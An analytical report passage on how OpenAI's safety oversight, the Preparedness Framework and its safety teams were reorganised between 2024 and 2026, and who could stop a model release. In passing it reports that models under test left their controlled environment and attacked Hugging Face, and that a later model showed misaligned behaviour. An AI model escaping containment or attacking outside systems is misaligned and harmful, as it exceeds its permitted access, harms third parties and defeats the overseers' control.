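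The duty still involved some work, because part of OpenAI's safety work was already in the research organisation. The Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, lost both its leaders in May 2024. Holmes reported in The Information that OpenAI then moved the team's researchers into the wider research organisation. When Altman wrote about the frontier of safety, he was perhaps thinking of this kind of research rather than decisions about whether a model was safe to release.

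### Who could stop a release in 2025

OpenAI had two committees for such decisions, one on the board and one inside the company.

The board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise it on critical safety decisions, and Altman was one of the first members. He left that September, when the committee became an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced the changes in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Morris thought the company had removed Altman to avoid a conflict of interest. OpenAI later declined to comment on his departure.

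Nine days after that announcement, Murati resigned and Altman took charge of the company's technical leaders himself. He had just left the committee that checks safety decisions, and he was now more closely involved in the work it checks.

The internal committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a February report on its voluntary commitments that the group evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. The group's detailed rules are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI revised on 15 April 2025, three weeks after the promotions.

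OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It lists three capabilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

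Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper testing by experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on their planned safeguards and how well those work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections.

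"OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and which remaining risks to accept. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot block or "filibuster" a decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members for one year at a time and has the final say on changes to the framework.

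So Altman, or someone he chose, decided whether a model was safe enough to release. BNN Bloomberg's prediction could be right only in a limited sense, because Chen could argue for or against a release but had no final say unless Altman gave it to him.

Making one person responsible has some merit, because a committee can delay a decision without anyone having to answer for it. But Altman also had to answer for OpenAI's growth, and Heidecke worked for him. The board was the only formal check above Altman. Its committee could demand reports and review decisions, and the board could reverse them. This gives the board real power, but the committee depends heavily on what the company's executives tell it.

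The revised rules also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revision overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

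### The change at Preparedness that spring

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, left that role around the time of the March announcement. He wrote on LinkedIn in mid-April 2025 that he had become an "intern" three weeks earlier on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, which puts the move within a few days of 24 March.

Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported Candela's move. Neither the newsletter nor the OpenAI spokesperson who answered its questions linked the move to Chen's promotion. The spokesperson said the company had recently put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work over several teams. Sandhini Agarwal had already been leading the group for two months, so at least part of this reorganisation began before the March announcement. Candela said he moved because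 he had drifted away from hands-on work and wanted to build things again. The matching dates of his move and Chen's promotion give little reason to look for another explanation.

Candela was the second head of Preparedness to leave the post in less than a year. OpenAI had moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Another former employee recalled never being able to tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Two anonymous former employees are a small sample, but a clear reporting line should prevent the confusion that the second described.

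### From Altman to Chen

In May 2025, Altman promised to spend more time on Safety Systems. In March 2026, The Information reported that he had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. At the same time, he told them that OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model, code-named Spud.

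*Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an Intelligibberish blog post based on The Information's story, reports that Chen took over safety and Brockman took over security. A blog's summary is weak evidence by itself, but Chen was reorganising the safety teams by July, which he could hardly have done without authority over them.

OpenAI had also closed its Mission Alignment team shortly before the handover. Platformer reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

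The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which overstates the newer team's importance. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment for technical research, whereas Platformer described Mission Alignment's job as promoting the company's stated mission. Its closure probably had little effect on how OpenAI tested models. But Achiam had reported directly to Altman when he took the Mission Alignment post, so Altman lost a senior colleague whose main job was to ask whether the company was keeping to its purpose.

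Chen announced his own reorganisation in July 2026, in a memo that Zeff described in Wired. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary on the memo.

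In sixteen months, the head of Safety Systems went from reporting directly to the chief executive to being three levels below him, with Glaese and Chen in between.

| Date | What happened | Whom the safety teams answered to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman names six direct reports, including the heads of mission alignment and information security | Unclear for Safety Systems, which he does not mention | Altman's note to staff |
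| March 2025 | Altman asks Chen to advance capability and safety | Very probably Altman | OpenAI; inferred from the May message |
| May 2025 | Altman says he will focus more on Safety Systems | Altman | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security | Reportedly Chen for safety and Brockman for security | The Information; Intelligibberish |
| July 2026 | Chen reorganises the safety teams; Heidecke announces that he is leaving | Glaese, who reports to Chen | Zeff; *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* |

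Nobody has reported whether Altman also designated Chen to make the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework. If he did not, Altman still decides under the April 2025 rules whether to release a model, even though he no longer supervises the people who assess it.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI filled the vacancy at Preparedness in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He was still head of preparedness when Heidecke's departure became public in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial.

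An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, which had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams each taking over one kind of risk.

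The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether this still counts as a team. Scandinaro no longer runs it and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. That job is narrower but not minor. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI admitted it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. Jain now has to work out how the different risks fit together, in addition to running the rest of Safety Systems.

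OpenAI had tried something similar in April 2025, when it spread preparedness work over several teams and relied on the Safety Advisory Group for governance. It hired a head of preparedness the following February, presumably because it saw some value in having one.

The timing of the reported decision drew more attention than the structure. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* noted that it came days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their controlled environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Outside experts had already asked whether OpenAI's models had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the framework is voluntary, although European Union law requires leading developers to adopt such a policy.

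OpenAI paused training for two weeks that summer and announced new security rules, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The Next Web reported that the company had slowed work on its next model in early August, after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the Critical threshold. This may have been the same pause. The Next Web argued that a named team had previously "owned that call", and that it was now less clear who did. But under the April 2025 rules, the Preparedness team never had the power to stop a model. It could supply evidence and the Safety Advisory Group could recommend a halt, but Altman or his designee would decide. OpenAI has not said who made the decision in August.

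### Whether safety should sit inside research

Long before Chen took over the safety teams, critics complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. When Jan Leike resigned from Superalignment in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He told the Financial Times much the same in August 2026. Obsolete, citing an earlier Fortune story, wrote that Superalignment had never received all the computing power OpenAI promised it.

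A few days after Leike left, OpenAI (2024) wrote that safety work had "always happened across OpenAI", not only in a separate team. Chen argued more specifically in his 2026 memo that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models much faster and releasing them more often. He told Wired that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

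Chen has a good point about timing. If a safety team first sees a model shortly before launch, it can do little except approve it or cause an expensive delay. A team that works alongside the researchers may be able to change how they train the model. The Next Web made a similar case for splitting up the Preparedness work, arguing that the people who assess a risk would work with the engineers who can reduce it, while a central team's warnings are easier to ignore.

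Chen's argument is weaker on independence. A safety leader who reports to the head of research has less power to delay a model that person wants to finish. Chen also took the faster pace as given, although OpenAI sets that pace and could have eased the coordination problem by releasing models less often. GPT-5.6 came out in the week of his memo and, compared with earlier models, showed what OpenAI called concerning forms of misaligned behaviour.

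The conflict is sharpest over AI self-improvement. Chen's main research goal is to build an automated AI researcher, and fully automated AI research is a Critical capability under the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI succeeds before it has specified adequate safeguards, it must halt further development. The staff who would have to report that Chen's project had reached this point now work for Chen, through Jain and Glaese. This puts them in an awkward position, though they may well report it honestly, and Pachocki, who leads research with Chen, has publicly called for slower scaling.

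Reporting to Altman had not solved the problem either. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and the company released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report. OpenAI replied that its practices were still "really rigorous" and that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Fair or not, these criticisms came when Safety Systems very probably answered directly to Altman. Altman and Chen both have strong reasons to want the next model out soon. Holmes objected in 2024 that OpenAI's new safety structure seemed to give Altman more power, and the critics of 2026 objected to Chen having that power.

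OpenAI could meet both concerns by placing safety staff in the research teams and having their head report to someone other than Chen, such as the board's committee. Chen's reasons for integration do not justify having the head of safety report to him.

It is harder to show that the reorganisation has made any particular model less safe. Gizmodo listed several departed safety leaders but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to ship products faster. It suggested that the young industry may still be working out where safety checks belong.

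The turnover is a problem even if that is right. Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal left or announced their departures in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year. Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that the repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. Chen reorganised the safety teams to improve coordination, but he probably made it harder in the short term.
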